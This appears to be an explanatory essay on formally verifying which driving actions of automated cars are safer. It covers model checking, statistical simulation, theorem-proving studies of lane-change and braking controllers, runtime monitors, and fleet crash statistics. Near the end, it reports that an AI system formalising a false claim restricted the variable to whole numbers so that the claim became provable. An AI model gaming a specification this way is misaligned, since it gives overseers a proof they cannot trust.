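For other questions, tools compute bounds. Storm supports POMDPs, as Volk and colleagues show, but *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the report on a 2023 tool competition, covers advanced problems for which tools are only beginning to appear. The lowest risk achievable with full information is a lower bound on the risk, since a policy can always ignore extra information. For the street with the van, this bound is 0.0004. Any policy that uses only the real observations gives an upper bound, such as 0.004 for always slowing down. As with interval iteration, bounds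 that don't overlap prove which of two actions is safer, even though undecidability means that no method can settle every case.

### Making the model smaller

Engineers have several ways to avoid checking every joint state. The table shows them applied to the five road users, counting only positions and assuming that each user moves at most one position per step.

| Approach | States | What it gives up |
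|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10,000,000,000 | Nothing |
| Ten steps from one known situation | At most 4,084,101 | Later dangers and other starting situations |
| The car with one other road user at a time | 4 × 10,000 | Interactions among the others |
| Positions merged into blocks of five | 3,200,000 | Differences within a block |

A short horizon helps because each road user can reach at most 21 positions in ten steps, so five road users have at most 21⁵, or about four million, combinations of positions. Checking PAC-MAN also required a short horizon. The reduction applies to one starting situation, so an engineer who wants answers for every situation in advance has to repeat the check for each one.

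A system that considers other road users one at a time must then combine their separate risks. For a fixed plan, the total risk is at least the largest of these risks and at most their sum. Suppose braking carries risks of 0.001, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 from four other road users. The total is then between 0.001 and 0.0025. If swerving carries a risk of 0.003 from a cyclist alone, braking is safer, and showing this doesn't require a joint model of all four. But each separate risk must be correct, and it may not be if, for example, a pedestrian's decision to cross depends on what the cyclist does.

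Merging states that aren't equivalent can reverse the verdict on which action is safer, as it did with the gravel verge and the paved shoulder. The tool STAMINA uses another form of abstraction, building only the part of the model that a run is likely to reach. The error is at most the probability that a run leaves that part. If that probability is 0.0001, the result can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

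The system can also check its current situation while running. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly run a model checker as their map changes. In another project, underwater vehicles used probabilistic model checking to plan how to collect data from sensors, and the resulting policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. These robots and vehicles have time to calculate, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second, so it needs a default action in case the check finishes too late. Checking during the journey also means that nobody knows beforehand whether every check will succeed.

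### Simulation with statistical guarantees

Statistical model checking replaces the search through all states with many random simulations. It only has to keep track of the current state of each run, so it can handle the five road users with their speeds and intentions, but it gives a result that is probably right instead of a proof.

To find out which of two actions has the lower risk, an engineer simulates both and compares the crash rates. If the true risks are p and q, the number of runs needed for each action is about

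n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the risks are equal, the test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test misses a real difference of this size 20% of the time. When q is twice p and both are small, the formula simplifies to roughly 23.5/p.

| Risk of one action | Risk of the other | Runs per action |
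|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |

Almost all these runs end without a crash, so the test in the third row depends on about 24 crashes for one action and 47 for the other. If each simulation takes a hundredth of a second, that row needs about 40 minutes per action and the fourth needs almost three days. Detecting a small relative difference also requires many runs, as the last row shows.

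Engineers can reduce these numbers by making rare events more common in the simulator and giving the resulting crashes less weight. If pedestrians step out 100 times as often as in reality, each crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that statistical model checking works particularly well when the model contains no choices and the horizon is finite. To compare actions with it, the engineer must therefore fix the policy followed after each action. Simulating a car that always stops on the shoulder gives no information about a car that rejoins traffic, so statistical model checking can't easily support a claim about every policy.

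### A fault in lane-changing software

The decision software inside a car can be much smaller than a model of the traffic around it. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) studied a module that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing for automated cars. When a planner requests a lane change to the left or right, the module manages the steps of the change.

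The researchers checked one requirement with three methods: any lane change must be to the side that the car has indicated.

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica, a tool for checking state machines | Modelled the code as a state machine with 20 variables | Fault found, with a sequence of 43 events leading to it |
| TLA+, a specification language with a model checker | Rewrote the code as a 250-line specification | Fault found, with a 5-step sequence |
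| SPARK, a programming language with proof tools | Rewrote the code and added a contract to each part | Inconclusive |

An earlier study of the module had reported that the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues confirmed this with a stricter version of the requirement. The Supremica model had 1,522,117 reachable states, and the check took less than a second.

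In SPARK, a contract specifies what must be true before and after a part of the program runs. The researchers first wrote one contract for the whole module, which was not enough, then added contracts for its parts. SPARK proved most of them automatically, but not the one that contained the requirement. The failure could have meant that the code was wrong or that the tool needed more detailed contracts, and the researchers would have had to investigate by hand to find out which. They concluded that they should have broken the requirement into contracts before writing the code.

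Selvaraj and colleagues don't say how many hours they spent. They had to translate the original MATLAB code by hand for each method. They report that learning the tools was easier than choosing the right level of detail and stating the requirement precisely. Supremica and TLA+ don't connect to the company's other tools, so engineers would have to keep the formal model and the software consistent by hand.

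The study is good evidence that model checking can find dangerous faults in real driving software. But the check was feasible because it left out the physics and the movements of other vehicles. It also tests only absolute safety, so it can show that the car turns the wrong way, but not whether changing lanes was safer than staying put.

### Proofs for driving in lane

A later study by the same researchers, *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022), included the car's motion. It used the theorem prover KeYmaera X, so the number of states doesn't matter.

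The design combines a nominal controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, with a simple safety controller. The nominal controller requests an acceleration. The safety controller passes the request on if the car could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise brakes as hard as possible. Only the safety controller needs a detailed proof, because the model lets the nominal controller request anything within fixed limits.

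Selvaraj and colleagues proved five versions safe. The most cautious assumes the car will accelerate as hard as it can until the next decision, while a more permissive version uses the acceleration that the nominal controller requests. For the earlier car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, the cautious version intervenes at 54.35 metres, as before. If the nominal controller already requests gentle braking at 2 m/s², the permissive version can intervene as late as 45.85 metres.

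The obvious formula for the permissive version can underestimate the distance a car needs to stop. Suppose a car is moving at 2 m/s, decides once a second and can brake at 8 m/s². It is 0.3 metres from the line where it must stop, and the nominal controller requests braking at 4 m/s². The formula assumes that the car will stop, roll backwards for the rest of the second and then need to brake again. This gives a required distance of only 0.25 metres, so the safety controller allows the request. The car actually needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it crosses the line.

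The researchers corrected the formula by treating a car that stops early as a separate case. They also found that KeYmaera X would have accepted the faulty formula under a slightly different model that represents the car only at the end of each full interval between decisions. A computer-checked proof can therefore miss a dangerous fault because of one small modelling choice.

They then proved that the permissive version never needs a longer distance than either of two alternatives, whatever the speeds and braking limits. This relational proof compares how early two controllers intervene. It doesn't rank their safety, since the researchers had already proved that all three stop in time.

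The proofs assume that the critical point is never closer than the car's shortest stopping distance, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. They therefore don't apply if another car pulls in 30 metres ahead and stops, although relative safety matters most in such emergencies. The models also assume that the car carries out each command exactly and never rolls backwards, which could fail on a steep, icy road.

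### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks whether the car's measurements are still possible in the verified model. If the model guarantees braking of at least 5 m/s², a car that brakes from 20 m/s should be travelling at 17.5 m/s or less after half a second. If it is still going at 18.2 m/s, it is braking at only 3.6 m/s², and the safety proof no longer applies. At that rate, it will need about 56 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40.

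Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex derives such tests from a hybrid program, with a proof that the model's guarantees hold for the real system as long as it passes the tests. Selvaraj and colleagues note that other researchers have combined KeYmaera X with runtime monitoring to protect controllers that learn by trial and error.

A monitor detects a problem only after it has started. The car with weak brakes has already travelled almost ten metres when the warning comes. Sensor errors can hide a violation or cause a false alarm, so the test has to allow for them.

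Probabilities are harder to monitor than physical limits. If a model gives each pedestrian a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping into the road, a single pedestrian who does so doesn't contradict it. Seeing five or more in 1,000 do so would be much stronger evidence against the model, since that would happen only about 0.4% of the time if the model were right. But collecting that evidence takes 1,000 pedestrians, so monitoring can correct the model between journeys but is of little use in an emergency.

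When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a fallback. For example, the safety controller of Selvaraj and colleagues replaces an unsafe request with hard braking. The system has to switch while the fallback still works, so their test looks ahead to the next decision instead of waiting until the last possible moment.

Hard braking would be a poor choice if the alarm concerned the brakes, because its safety proof assumes that they work. Engineers can prepare a second fallback and prove it safe under weaker assumptions. If they count on only 3 m/s² of braking, for example, the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The car would have to keep that distance clear at all times, making it slower and more cautious even when nothing is wrong.

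Fallbacks have their own risks. If a monitor's false alarms trigger an emergency stop every 1,000 km on average, and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, false alarms alone cause an average of one crash every 10 million km. Deciding when to switch to the fallback therefore also requires comparing two imperfect actions.

### What cheaper proofs change

Selvaraj and colleagues had to find the key invariants for their 2022 proofs by hand. AI systems can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's project with the company Theorem took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239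 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. They show that each program ends normally, with no crash or memory error, for every input smaller than 64 MB. A small, trusted part of the proof checker Rocq verified each proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude's reasoning. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

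For driving, proofs that take little work could remove some of the obstacles that Selvaraj and colleagues met. Engineers could prove that the code in the car implements the verified safety controller, and repeat the proof after every update. Koopman and colleagues suggest a separate proof for each set of driving conditions, which also becomes more practical if a hundred proofs take little more work than one.

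A model of a processor can be very accurate because the processor's designers specify exactly what each instruction does. No such specification exists for pedestrians or for the grip of a wet road, so a model of traffic is harder to validate. An AI system could quickly prove that braking is safer than swerving in a given model, but the proof would provide no evidence that people step into the road as often as the model assumes.

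Even software models can be wrong when AI writes them. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the model and the specification. They cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote specifications of real systems that scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to model a particular database's version of a published algorithm, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper.

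Tolmach and Klaus also warn about assumptions that nothing can satisfy. In one example, an AI system had to formalise the incorrect claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. It restricted x to whole numbers, none of which satisfy 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if a traffic model's assumptions required the car ahead to be both at least 40 metres away and at most 30, every manoeuvre would be provably safer than every other. A simple precaution is to check that at least one realistic run satisfies all the assumptions.

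One of their suggestions is to run a program and its model on the same inputs and compare the results. Engineers could do the same for driving by replaying recorded journeys and checking whether the model allows each movement that a car or pedestrian made. Passing this test wouldn't prove the model correct, but a failure would show where it is wrong.

### One decision or a whole fleet

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars' crash rates per mile with those of human drivers. These rates don't depend on a traffic model, and they reflect the effects of worn brakes, faulty sensors and the behaviour of real pedestrians, which a proof has to make assumptions about. They are much better evidence of how safe it is to ride in one of these cars than any existing proof.

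But rare events take a long time to measure. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower.

Fleet statistics also average over millions of decisions, so they can hide a bad one. Suppose a car faces the brake-or-swerve choice once in a million miles and always brakes, with a crash risk of 0.02, even though swerving and then stopping would have a risk of 0.005. The mistake causes 1.5 extra crashes per 100 million miles. If the fleet has 100 crashes over that distance, nobody would notice the difference.

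To find the mistake from road data alone, the company would have to try both actions and compare the results. By the formula for simulations, telling these two risks apart takes about 860 encounters per action. At one encounter per million miles, that is about 1.7 billion miles of driving for both actions, with around 17 crashes from braking and four from swerving.
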